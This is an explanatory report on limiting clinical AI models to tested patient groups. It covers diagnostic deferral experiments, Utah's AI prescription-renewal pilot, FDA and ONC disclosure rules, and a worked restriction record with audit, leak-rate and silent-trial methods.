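| Outcome in 200 cases | Decide or abstain | Decide, ask or defer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 32 | 30 |
| No diagnosis | 63 | 92 |
| Share of diagnoses that were wrong | 23% | 28% |

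With the extra option, Qwen made 27 fewer correct diagnoses and only two fewer wrong ones. The loss of correct diagnoses was statistically significant, but the change in wrong ones could easily be due to chance. In the 50 cases with complete information, wrong diagnoses fell from nine to two, but Qwen gave no diagnosis in 25 of these cases because it requested information that did not exist.

Asking a question also seemed to make Qwen more likely to give a diagnosis, but no more accurate. It gave a diagnosis in 68% of cases after the answer to a question it had chosen and in 57% after the answer to a random one, a difference the researchers consider inconclusive. About two thirds of the diagnoses were right either way.

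DDXPlus records the correct diagnosis but not whether a model should have decided, asked or deferred, so the experiment cannot show which model behaved most appropriately. But the experiment suggests that a hospital should not rely on the model to handle missing facts. If a safe dose depends on kidney function, the software should require a value for it, whether or not the model asks for one.

### Rating the evidence without seeing the diagnosis

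Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, looked for a better signal than the model's confidence. They used a version of Qwen small enough to run on a hospital's own computers. In most of their experiments, the model questioned a simulated patient, ordered tests and submitted a diagnosis after at most ten rounds. When prompted to state a probability directly, it gave either 1.0 or 0.95 in more than 60% of cases, so no threshold could cleanly separate the best half of the cases from the rest.

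They then hid the diagnosis and the reasoning and had the same model rate whether the evidence it had collected was enough to support a diagnosis. The rating has five levels, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and the score is their average, weighted by the probability the model gives each level. If it gives 60% to the top level, 30% to the next and 10% to the middle one, the score is 0.875. They also corrected for the model's tendency to favour some levels regardless of the evidence. Because the model can't see the diagnosis or the reasoning when it rates the evidence, a persuasive argument for a wrong diagnosis cannot raise the score.

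The hospital would use these scores in a protocol with three tiers:

1. In the single-run tier, the model carries out one consultation per patient. The hospital accepts the diagnoses in the half of cases with the highest scores, and clinicians review the rest.
2. In the five-run tier, the model repeats each consultation five times, and the hospital accepts the half of cases in which the diagnoses agree most.
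3. In the full-deferral tier, clinicians review every case.

To choose a tier, the hospital first runs the model on 120 to 300 of its own cases with known diagnoses. It may use a tier only if the lower 95% confidence limit for the accuracy of accepted diagnoses is at least 95%, which allows three errors in 150 accepted cases and none in 60. The hospital tries the cheapest tier first, and if neither of the first two passes, it defers every case.

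Qiu and colleagues simulated this choice 200 times for each of four sets of cases:

| Cases | Correct overall | Correct in the half with the highest scores | Most common result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 551 with common acute conditions | 84% | 98.9% | Single run (98% of simulations) |
| 599 with acute abdominal pain | 81% | 96.7% | Five runs (82%) |
| 274 from nine groups of specialties | 48% | 55% | Full deferral (100%) |
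| 181 with liver cancer | 92% | 98.9% | Full deferral (72%) |

For the common acute conditions, one consultation with a rating worked as well as five consultations and used about 80% less computing. In the abdominal cases, the evidence was often sufficient but the model misread it. For one patient with gallstones and an inflamed gallbladder, the rating was high (0.853) even though the model diagnosed only a painful spasm. The model got the diagnosis right in the other four consultations, so repetition can correct this kind of mistake.

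Repetition did not help enough with the mixed specialties. The model missed even a lower target of 90% there. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a much more capable model, also missed it, with 86% correct in the top half. Full deferral fits here because it stops automatic acceptance for a whole service instead of relying on the model to detect each hard case.

Among the liver cases, only one of the 91 highest-scoring diagnoses was wrong, but with 120 calibration cases and no room for error, that one was usually enough to fail the test. The good accuracy was also misleading. It matched that of a simple program that searched the scan reports for the names of cancers, so the model may mostly have repeated what radiologists had already concluded. When the researchers removed the radiologists' conclusions, accuracy in the top half fell to 94.5%, and without any scan reports it fell to 84.6%. The model then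 misdiagnosed several patients in run after run. When all the runs lack the same information, their agreement is therefore poor evidence that a diagnosis is right.

The clinicians who review the remaining cases also need protection from the model's mistakes. Among the common acute conditions, 85 of the model's 88 wrong diagnoses were in the half of cases it sent for review, where nearly a third of its diagnoses were wrong. Qiu and colleagues recommend that the screen hide the diagnosis and reasoning by default and show the evidence with a warning of low reliability. This recommendation fits the evidence on automation bias, but their results come from past records and include no clinicians. The warning itself might affect decisions, as the deferral message may have done in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment.

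### The FDA's discussion paper

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is still working out how to approve medical devices that accept open-ended requests. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. In August 2026 the FDA invited comments on a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which covers risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) counts 26 questions in the paper, including some about agents.

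An FDA discussion paper outlines a possible framework for assessing the risk of a generative AI medical device on two axes, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices*. It also proposes evaluating a product's competency before sale, first with benchmark tests outside clinical care and then with clinical confirmation. The FDA stresses that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and that it does not consider whether the agency could legally adopt these approaches. A hospital therefore can't treat it as a standard to comply with.

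Competency testing uses a sample of inputs because nobody can try them all. Doctors qualify in a similar way, by passing examinations on a sample of questions and then practising under supervision. Health professionals also have a scope of practice, which is the set of tasks their licence allows. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, lists licensing as one of four possible long-term models for regulating AI. Under this model, the FDA would evaluate a system's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the licensing division would enforce the rules afterwards.

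But success on a sample of questions may be weaker evidence of a model's ability than of a doctor's. The small model that Qiu and colleagues tested was right in 84% of the common acute cases and 48% of the mixed ones, although the two sets had different scoring rules. A model's scope of practice should therefore include only tasks and patients like those in its tests.

### Utah's trial of automated prescription renewals

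Utah is testing a written scope for an AI system that renews prescriptions. State and federal laws do not technically allow AI to do this, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which Utah and Doctronic have signed, although it is still titled a draft.

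Doctronic's system may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if the drug is on a list of 192. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances, which are drugs with special legal restrictions because people may misuse them. A request goes through these steps:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the medicine's label or bottle.
2. The system matches the name and checks a prescription database for anything more recent. If the dose or schedule has changed, the case goes to a physician.
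3. It asks about the patient's condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies and any laboratory tests that are due.
4. It either approves the renewal or escalates the case to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician at any point.

For the first 250 patients, a physician must review each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision afterwards, then check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes the first stage as 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, which would be much stricter than the agreement's 250 patients.

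The list has 192 drugs, so 250 patients would average 1.3 per drug if each renewed one prescription. Even if physicians found no dangerous renewals among 250, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2%. The agreement requires Doctronic to report measures such as how often physicians agree with the system, but sets no pass mark for moving to the next stage.

The list also shows how hard it is to define a scope by drug names alone. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's web page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, rules out addictive substances, yet the original list includes a headache medicine containing butalbital, a barbiturate that can cause dependence. The list also includes the painkiller ketorolac. American labelling limits use of the tablets to five days, so a 30-day renewal would be wrong.

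Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months as percentages. Out of every 1,000 requests, they would mean roughly the following:

| | Requests | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| System recommended renewal | 720 | 655 | 65 wanted more information first |
| System escalated the case | 280 | 193 | 87 thought it too cautious |

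A second physician reviewed the cases where the first had wanted more information. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of the recommended renewals, and neither did in about 22 of the 720. The second review could only raise the agreement rate, because the renewals that the first physician approved got no second review. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and were judging recommendations the system had already made, so automation bias may have increased their agreement. If the same rate continued into the final stage, the monthly checks would include only one or two of every 22 such renewals.

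After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. In its own analyses, Doctronic rated the disagreements between its system and physicians as a minor-to-moderate risk at most. An outside team had tried to misuse the system and had found possible weaknesses. The state said the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely, but it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

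In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board called for the trial to be suspended. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes their argument that a renewal requires clinical reassessment, for example to adjust the dose or check for side effects. Officials refused in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that a physician was still reviewing every decision. This answers the objection only for the first stage, because the purpose of the trial is to remove that review. The state has since removed one drug from the list, strengthened its health record requirements and begun an independent evaluation.

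A newer Utah trial, by the company August AI, also limits which patients are eligible. It covers only stable adults on maintenance medicines and screens them for suicidal thoughts, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). These limits are closer to a proper failure list, because a drug that is safe to renew for one patient may be dangerous for another.

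Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law cited by TechTarget, warns of "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes an accepted system with less scrutiny than the system first received. Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that they hope to add drugs, including some for diabetes, and that they can adjust the system to approve more renewals. The agreement lets the director of the state's AI office give written approval for changes to the company's plan after consulting the licensing division, and it does not require new tests before such a change.

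## Writing the restriction down

Utah's list of renewable drugs left out details that the renewal system needed, such as the time limit on ketorolac. A hospital's restriction can also leave out necessary details, because several people act on it and they need different information. The engineer who programs the routing software needs exact fields and limits. The radiologist on duty needs to know which films to read without the model and how soon. An auditor a year later needs to know what should have happened to each film. The restriction record puts all of this in one document.

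### A complete record

Nobody has tested the heart model on men with a BMI above 40, so the invented hospital has decided to withhold its predictions for them provisionally. Its record might look like this, with invented dates, version numbers and limits:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record | R-07, version 1, in force from 14 December 2026 |
| Software | Heart model 3.2, routing software 5.1 |
| Membership rule | Recorded sex is male and BMI is above 40.0 |
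| Data fields | Sex, height and weight from the patient's record. BMI is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. The weight must be less than six months old and the BMI between 10 and 100. |
| Evidence | In a published test, the model caught about 4 of 37 enlarged hearts in a computer-generated group of films where heavy men were unusually common (11%, 95% interval 4% to 25%). Nobody has measured its sensitivity for the men this rule selects. |
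| Status | Never tested |
| Action | The model scores the film. The software stores the score and hides it from all clinical staff, whether it is positive or negative. |
| Message | "No AI result. Nobody has tested the model in men with a BMI above 40. Please assess the heart size yourself." |
| Decision | The senior chest radiologist on duty records whether the heart is enlarged within four hours, or 30 minutes for an urgent film. After that, the software alerts the second radiologist on the rota. No report goes out until one of them has decided. |
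| Missing data | If sex is missing, treat the patient as male. If a man's BMI is missing, too old or impossible, the radiographer measures him or asks him. If neither works, the radiographer presses "unable to measure" and the film follows the same route, with the message "No AI result, because the patient's BMI is unknown. Please assess the heart size yourself." If the records system is offline, hide every score. |
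| Log | For each film: the values used, the message shown, who decided, what they decided and when |
| Owner | The clinical director of radiology, who alone can approve an exception, in writing |
| Review | 14 June 2027, and before any update to either piece of software. The restriction stays in force if nobody carries out the review. |
| Test for lifting | Radiologists read archived films from men who meet the rule, with and without the score, some weeks apart. The films include at least 200 enlarged and 500 normal hearts. The owner may lift the restriction if the radiologists find at least as many enlarged hearts with the score, the 95% interval excludes a loss of more than 5 percentage points, and false alarms rise by no more than 3 points. |

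Some of these entries are detailed so that the restriction doesn't miss cases it should cover. A man who is 1.80 metres tall has a BMI of 39 at 127 kilograms and just over 40 at 130, so gaining 3 kilograms can move him into the failure region while a BMI based on his old weight still places him outside it.

The entry on missing data also affects staffing. By the earlier estimates, radiographers would fail to get a BMI for about 25 men a week. The senior radiologist would therefore receive about 55 films a week instead of 32, which would take five and a half hours at six minutes each.

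The evidence and the status have separate entries because the hospital suspects a problem but has not yet confirmed it. If somebody shortened the two entries to "fails in obese men", later readers would assume that the hospital had measured this, and the message on the screen would present a suspicion to radiologists as fact.

The restriction needs to specify whether it continues or lapses if the review doesn't happen on time. If it lapsed on 14 June, a cancelled meeting would put untested predictions back on the screen. If it continues, the men may go without a useful score for a few more months, which is probably the smaller harm while radiologists do fairly well on their own. For a group that clinicians diagnose badly without the model, the hospital might let the restriction lapse instead.

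The test for lifting the restriction uses 200 films with enlarged hearts. Suppose that radiologists' readings with and without the score disagree on 10% of these films. The 95% interval then extends about 4.4 points either side of the measured difference, so a measured difference of zero would pass. With 100 films, the interval extends 6.2 points and the same result would fail. About 133 of the men's films show an enlarged heart each year, so the hospital needs about 18 months of archived films to reach 200.

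WISeR, a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance, illustrates the value of a log. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human review raised the figure to 84%, according to records described in Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Reviewers therefore reversed about 58% of the cases the AI had not approved. The public knows this only because the government kept records of the reviews and a campaign group, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, sued to obtain them.

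### "Use with caution in obese patients"

Many hospitals and suppliers would replace the whole record with a line like this one. An engineer could not program it, because "caution" could mean reading the film twice, ignoring a negative result or just thinking harder. The line also covers patients for whom there is no particular reason to suspect the model. Doctors usually define obesity as a BMI of 30 or more, which includes about four in ten American adults. If the hospital's patients are similar, the line applies to about 400 of its 1,000 weekly films, including those of women, who are not a group the model is particularly suspected of failing on.

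A radiologist would have the same difficulty. The line does not specify that the suspected error is a missed enlarged heart, so a cautious reader might distrust the model's positive results and miss more enlarged hearts. It also applies to two in every five films, which is too many for anyone to keep reading with special caution.

With the full record, an auditor can list the year's films from men with a BMI above 40, about 1,664 of them, and count how many had a visible score, how many waited longer than four hours and how many went out without a radiologist's decision. The auditor could never find a breach of the vague line, because every film complies as long as the radiologist claims to have been careful. After a missed diagnosis, though, the hospital or the supplier can still use that line to show that it had warned the radiologist.

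### Documents for different readers

The restriction record is an internal document, and it overlaps with several others that suppliers and hospitals already write:

| Document | Writer | Main readers | What it should contain about these men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling or instructions for use | Supplier | Buyers and clinicians | Whether the model is intended for them, and its known limits |
| Model card | Supplier | The hospital's AI committee | Test results by sex and BMI, with the number of cases |
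| Risk management file | Supplier | The supplier's engineers and its regulators | The hazard, its likely frequency and severity, and the measure that controls it |
| Hazard log | Supplier and hospital | Safety staff | How a missed enlarged heart could harm a patient in this hospital, and who is responsible for preventing it |
| Local policy | Hospital | Staff on duty | Who reads the films, and how soon |
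| Restriction record | Hospital | Engineers, the owner and auditors | The full rule, as above |

US regulations require the labelling of prescription devices to include relevant hazards, contraindications and precautions. A contraindication is a situation in which nobody should use the device because the risk clearly outweighs any benefit. A group of patients on whom the device was not tested rarely meets that standard, because nobody knows the risk. The supplier is more likely to mention the group as a limitation or leave it out.

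The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices recommends that labelling describe the data behind the model, its performance in different groups and its known limitations, and it offers a model card as one possible format. A draft has no legal force, and even final FDA guidance normally only makes recommendations, so a hospital should check which version is current and not assume that a product's label follows it. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA's discussion paper on generative AI raises uncertainty about the true bounds of a device's intended use as one risk. That uncertainty would make a limit on the device's use hard to write.

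EU medical device rules already require instructions to list contraindications and intended patients. For high-risk systems, Article 13 of the AI Act also requires the supplier to state the model's accuracy, the circumstances that could affect it, any foreseeable circumstance that could endanger health, and the kind of input data the model needs. The supplier must also give the model's performance for specific groups of people "when appropriate", which leaves it considerable room to decide that a breakdown by BMI is unnecessary. Article 13 and the human oversight duties will apply to medical devices from August 2028. Hospitals will then have to follow the instructions, including any limits stated there, but may not be bound in the same way by limits in a separate model card.

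In 2019, researchers, mostly at Google, proposed model cards, short documents that report a model's results for different groups and list uses its developers advise against. A good card for the heart model would help the hospital's committee far more than the label would, because it would give the number of enlarged hearts in each group. But a model card may instead give only one accuracy figure for all patients.

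Hospitals often can't fill the gaps from public documents. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) examined the public summaries of 692 devices that the FDA authorised between 1995 and 2023. Only 3.6% of the summaries reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the tests, and 81.6% did not report their ages. Reporting how well a device worked for each group is much harder than describing who took part. The FDA or a device's customers may have seen fuller results, so these figures measure only what an outsider can learn before buying.

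### How a restriction gets lost between documents

Suppose the hospital has no restriction record and relies on the other documents. The finding about heavy men might pass through them like this:

1. The supplier's test report gives the result for the computer-generated group, where the model caught about 4 of 37 enlarged hearts.
2. The supplier's engineers enter a hazard in the risk management file, "reduced sensitivity in some patients with high BMI", and choose a sentence in the instructions as the control. The patients' sex and the size of the problem have disappeared.
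3. The technical writer who drafts the instructions assumes that the cause is poor image quality and writes "High BMI may affect image quality and performance." Readers can no longer tell that the model misses disease.
4. The hospital's safety officer copies this sentence into the hazard log and lists "staff awareness" as the control.
5. The radiology department turns the log entry into a line of local policy, "Use with caution in obese patients."
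6. The engineer who sets up the routing software never receives the policy, which contains nothing to program anyway. The model scores all the men's films and displays the results.

Each person in this chain has written a fair summary of the previous document. Even if each of the five handovers preserved the important details 90% of the time, all five would preserve them only 59% of the time.

The hospital can shorten the chain by asking the supplier for the original test results and writing the restriction record directly from them. The hazard log and local policy can then refer to R-07 instead of paraphrasing the restriction. The risk file and the instructions belong to the supplier, but the hospital can send its record to the supplier and ask for a correction.

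A restriction can also lapse after someone has written it down properly. An update may reset the routing software to its original settings, or the hospital may open a second site whose X-ray machines send films by another route. If the record names the clinical director personally instead of the post, no one is responsible for the restriction once that director leaves. The hospital can catch most of these problems by keeping one list of all its restrictions and requiring anyone who changes the software, equipment or staff rota to check it first.

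### The American rule on disclosing limits

Until 28 December 2026, US federal rules require some suppliers to disclose the limits of their models. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the federal health department, runs a certification programme for electronic record systems. Developers take part voluntarily, but hospitals need certified software for a Medicare programme that affects their payments. In 2024, 99% of hospitals reported having certified software, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

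ONC's HTI-1 rule of January 2024 covered predictive tools in these systems, such as the sepsis warning model described earlier. From January 2025, the developer had to make 31 "source attributes" of each tool available to users, including who had paid for it, what data it had learned from and how well it performed. Under "cautioned out-of-scope use", the developer also had to describe the tasks, situations and populations for which it advised against using the tool, along with known risks, limitations and unsuitable settings. The developer had to manage the tool's risks as well, but ONC did not set a minimum accuracy.

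This was the closest thing in American law to a compulsory list of failure regions, but it had large gaps. It covered only tools that the developer of the record system supplied, so a hospital that bought a chest X-ray model from a separate imaging company would usually have received nothing. A developer that had never tested its model on heavy men had no known failure to report for them.

A disclosed limit could still go unread because, as ONC (2024) explained, a hospital could let only selected users of the system view or change source attributes. For example, a warning about a group of patients could be on a page that the hospital's radiologists could not open.

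### The case for and against removal

In December 2025, ONC proposed to remove 34 of the programme's 60 criteria and revise seven. One of the revisions, according to ONC's fact sheet *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would "fully remove" what the office called the AI model card requirements.

The California Department of Justice (2026) quoted ONC's reasons in a letter opposing the change. ONC argued that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use source attributes, and that no public evidence showed any doctor, nurse or administrator opening one. It had also found no published evidence that the disclosures improved how hospitals evaluate or use AI. Record-system developers had complained that other technology companies sold similar AI without having to disclose anything. ONC also expected a lighter burden to encourage innovation.

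California replied by citing its inquiry, begun in 2022, into hospitals' use of such tools. Many hospitals said they relied on suppliers' assurances that a tool was ethical and unbiased, and that suppliers withheld important information as proprietary. California argued that ONC should improve the model cards if they were hard to use. Because nearly all hospitals use certified software, ONC's standards influence the whole market, including companies outside the programme.

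The two sides partly disagree about who reads model cards. Nonalgorithmic accepts that few clinicians read them during care but points out, as some of the public comments did, that the real readers are the hospital's governance, purchasing and safety teams. This is a strong point for restrictions, because the person who turns "not tested in men with a BMI above 40" into a routing rule may need to open the card only once, and every radiologist benefits without seeing it. How often clinicians open the cards is therefore a poor measure of the cards' value.

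Neither side has good evidence on whether the cards worked. The requirement had been in force for less than a year when ONC proposed to remove it, so there had been little time to publish a study. California's inquiry began before the cards existed, so it shows a need for information but not that the cards met it. California also cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and hospital group, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated AI transparency as important. That doesn't show that people read the cards. The most useful evidence would be a count of hospitals that restricted or rejected a tool because of its source attributes, and neither side offered one.

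ONC also made a cost argument. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports an estimated saving of $1.55 billion, or $108 million a year, but this figure covers the whole package of changes, not just the cards.

### The final rule

ONC released the final rule, HTI-5, on 26 October 2026. It dropped many of its proposals after objections, removing 14 criteria instead of 34, but it went ahead with this one despite opposition from a large majority of those who commented on it. The rule takes effect on 28 December. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* lists the deleted parts:

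- the requirement to support source attributes
- the requirement to let users see and change them
- the requirement to manage the risks of predictive tools
- the related duty to keep all this up to date.

Developers can still publish model cards voluntarily under the rule. ONC justified the change by saying that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. Nonalgorithmic counters that many decision-support tools in record systems fall outside the FDA's review.

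The discrimination rule is a weak substitute for disclosure. According to the California letter, the rule requires health-care providers to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. BMI is not on the list, and a model that reads only an X-ray may use none of these characteristics as an input. The rule also leaves providers to identify the tools, which is harder without the developer's disclosures.

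Hospitals and clinicians had objected that the change would leave them to vet AI on their own, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). ONC may return to AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6, which it could propose before the end of 2026, but it is unclear whether HTI-6 will include new disclosure requirements.

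In the meantime, an American hospital has to get the information through its contracts. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 attributes into the purchase agreement and asking for them again with every update. The invented hospital could make the terms more specific and require the supplier to:

- report sensitivity, specificity and the number of cases for men and women in each range of BMI, before the purchase and before every update
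- list the groups on which it has not tested the model
- tell the hospital within 14 days when it learns of a new failure region, including one that another customer found
- let the hospital hide the score for any group of patients it chooses.

The last term matters because a hospital may understand a failure and still be unable to act on it if the product always displays its score. The contract should also fix the price of these services. Legal 500 reports that commenters expected that some functions ONC no longer requires would return as optional modules or premium features, and that ONC assumed developers would invest their savings rather than cut prices.

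A large hospital group can probably get such terms, but a small hospital may have to accept the supplier's standard contract. If the supplier refuses to provide results for a group, the hospital can enter that group on its list as "never tested" and set a provisional restriction, as it did for the men in R-07.

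## Checking that restrictions work, and lifting them

The invented hospital can check whether every film is handled as set out in a record such as R-07. It should begin these checks before the restriction takes effect.

### Tests before launch

The hospital can replay last year's 52,000 films through a test copy of the routing software and list the films whose scores the software hides. Someone who did not set up the software should use the patients' records to make a separate list of the films R-07 covers. If a film appears on only one list, either the software has a fault or the person who set it up and the person checking it read the rule differently.

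Past films include few of the odd cases in which software tends to fail, so the tester should also invent some:

| Test case | Correct result under R-07 |
|---|---|
| Man, BMI exactly 40 | Score visible |
| Man, BMI 40.03 | Score hidden, though software that rounds to one decimal place before comparing would show it |
| Woman, BMI 43 | Score visible |
| Sex missing, BMI 43 | Score hidden |
| Man, BMI 38 from a seven-month-old weight | Radiographer measures him before any score appears |
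| Man, height entered as 18 metres | Radiographer measures him before any score appears |
| Records system offline | Every score hidden |
| Staff correct a man's BMI from 39 to 41 after his score has appeared | R-07 has no rule for this, so the hospital must add one |

The tester should look everywhere a score could appear, including phone apps and letters to family doctors. If the software sorts the radiologists' reading list by score, they can infer a film's hidden score from its position in the list.

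*A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends that before a model is used clinically, developers document stress tests on unusual images, such as those badly distorted by metal or showing anatomy unlike the training data. The hospital should repeat all these tests after every update.

### Measures once the restriction is running

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
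| Leak rate | Cases in the failure region whose output staff could see ÷ all cases in the region |
| Needless deferrals | Deferred cases from outside the region ÷ all deferred cases |
| Coverage by group | A group's cases with a usable output ÷ all the group's cases |
| Time to a human decision | Time from the case's arrival to the reviewer's recorded answer |
| Errors among deferred cases | Diseased patients whom reviewers missed ÷ all diseased patients deferred, with a similar figure for false alarms |
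| Override rate | Outputs that reviewers rejected ÷ outputs that they saw |

By the earlier estimates, R-07 sends the senior radiologist about 55 films a week. About 23 of these (42%) are deferred needlessly because they come from men whose BMI is below the limit but unknown. Better weighing would prevent most of these needless deferrals.

Overall coverage would be 94.5%. But suppose 40 patients a week arrive in wheelchairs, and 15 of them are men whom the radiographers can't weigh. Coverage for wheelchair users would be at most 62.5%, and the overall figure wouldn't show this.

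Decision times must include films that are still waiting. If the radiologist reads 50 films within an hour and never opens the other five, the average for completed films looks good. The share of all films that exceed the four-hour limit is a better measure.

Kirchhoff, Berns and colleagues (2026), in *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement*, say every measure should define which patients its denominator includes. They also distinguish between a system being switched on and a clinician seeing its output. Their framework is an untested proposal, and two of the researchers work for a company that sells diagnostic software, but both points matter here. A hospital that counts every stored score as one a clinician saw would greatly underestimate its override rate.

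### How many cases to audit for leaks

If an auditor finds no leaks in *n* randomly chosen cases, the true leak rate is probably below 3 ÷ *n* (the rule of three). For example, if 1% of cases leaked, the chance of finding none in 300 would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. An auditor who finds none in 300 can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. If the auditor finds one leak in those 300 cases, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

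At 32 films a week, 300 take a little over nine weeks to arrive. At a 1% leak rate, about 17 of the men's scores would be visible each year, including one or two for enlarged hearts.

The auditor must choose the 300 cases from those the software should have restricted. If the auditor picks them from the software's own list of hidden scores, the audit will find no leaks. An audit based on recorded BMI is better, but it misses men whose recorded weight is wrong. To find these men, radiographers would have to measure a sample of men whose scores were visible, starting with those just under the limit.

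The rule also assumes that leaks occur independently. But one fault may expose every score for a night, and an audit of ordinary weekdays would miss it. The auditor should separately check the days when the records system failed or someone changed the software.

### What a low override rate means

An override rate can be calculated only where reviewers see the model's output, so R-07 has none. Suppose another hospital shows its reviewers 1,000 outputs. If 20 are wrong and the reviewers reject all 20, the override rate is 2%. The rate is also 2% if 200 are wrong and the reviewers reject only 20 of them, letting through 180 errors.

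Reviewers may also notice an error and let it stand. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a doctor who thinks a thyroid nodule is harmless while an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. To override the tool, the doctor has to document and justify the decision not to take a biopsy. Kirchhoff and colleagues suggest comparing override rates by specialty and seniority. If senior staff reject most alerts and junior staff accept most, the cause might be poor alerts, a need for training or too much trust in the model.

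The hospital can measure reviewers' attention directly by mixing seeded test cases into their normal work. Each case is an archived film with a known diagnosis and a wrong output attached. Out of 50 such cases, attentive reviewers might reject 45 (a 95% interval of 79% to 96%), while inattentive reviewers might reject five (4% to 21%), so 50 cases are enough to tell the two groups apart. Airport screening software similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage.

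Staff should know that the hospital seeds cases, but not which ones. Each seeded case needs a test identity so that no false report reaches a patient's record. The software should reveal the test as soon as the reviewer answers. Seeded films with no output attached can also test the radiologist who reads the men's films under R-07.

In a blinded second read, another radiologist reads a random sample of real cases without seeing the model's output or the first radiologist's answer. This shows how reviewers perform on ordinary cases, but it is slow because, at 8% prevalence, 200 second reads include only about 16 enlarged hearts. The two readers may also make the same mistake, so some of the cases need an independent test, such as an ultrasound scan.

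The blinding matters because auditors, like anyone else, can be influenced. In *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Quality Assessment of Outpatient Mental Health*, McLeod, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied ten therapists who checked other therapists' notes against 13 criteria. When the company began showing these auditors a language model's verdicts, the average pass rate rose by about 2%, but individual auditors' changes ranged from −35% to +35%. The largest shifts were on criteria where auditors agreed with the model more than 90% of the time.

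The auditors checked different notes before and after the change, which could account for some of the shifts. Nobody had independently judged the notes, so the model may also have made some auditors more accurate. High agreement with a model is therefore poor evidence that either the model or the auditor is right.

### The evidence trap

A scope limit produces no evidence about the excluded group, so a hospital that imposed one for lack of evidence may never be able to lift it. Studies done elsewhere may not provide the missing evidence. Lunde (2026) found that only 34 of 1,357 AI devices authorised by the FDA were linked to registered prospective trials, and that studies often excluded vulnerable groups.

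The hospital can still test a restricted model by running it silently, as it already does for the men's films under R-07. The software stores the model's output without showing it to clinicians. If a scope limit applies because the model can't sensibly process a case, the hospital can at least keep the images and diagnoses to test a later version.

Testing on archived films is quicker, but they may differ from what the model receives in daily use. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that reads ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and predicts which infants will need surgery. In its first test, its AUROC was 0.90. The researchers then ran it silently on 523 images from new patients, where it classified every kidney as needing surgery and its AUROC was 0.50.

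No infant's care had depended on the faulty predictions. Their main cause was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNGs. Converting the new images raised the AUROC to 0.85, and a retrained model reached 0.91 in a second silent trial. The researchers had suspected that the new patients were too young, or that the affected kidney was more often on the right, but adjusting for both barely helped.

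In the second trial, Kwong and colleagues found 100% sensitivity for girls. That result came from only six images of kidneys that needed surgery, so the true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 61%.

Silent running requires a reliable answer to compare with each stored output. This is easy to get for some models. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes six months of hidden predictions of how long 1,052 admissions would last, and the hospital's records supplied the actual length of every stay. For enlarged hearts, someone has to establish the diagnosis, and the radiologist's report is an imperfect standard because radiologists miss some cases. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent trials, few of which reported checking outputs against what had happened to patients.

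Silent running can't show how clinicians would respond to the output, so R-07 also requires a reading test. *High Time for Pathology AI* adds that silent running can't directly show whether a model reduces workload or reporting time.

### Privacy and the duty to act

Silent running uses patients' data without offering them any immediate benefit. The hospital should store only the data needed for the comparison, limit who can open it and set a date for deleting it. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, the contract should prevent the supplier from keeping the men's films for other purposes.

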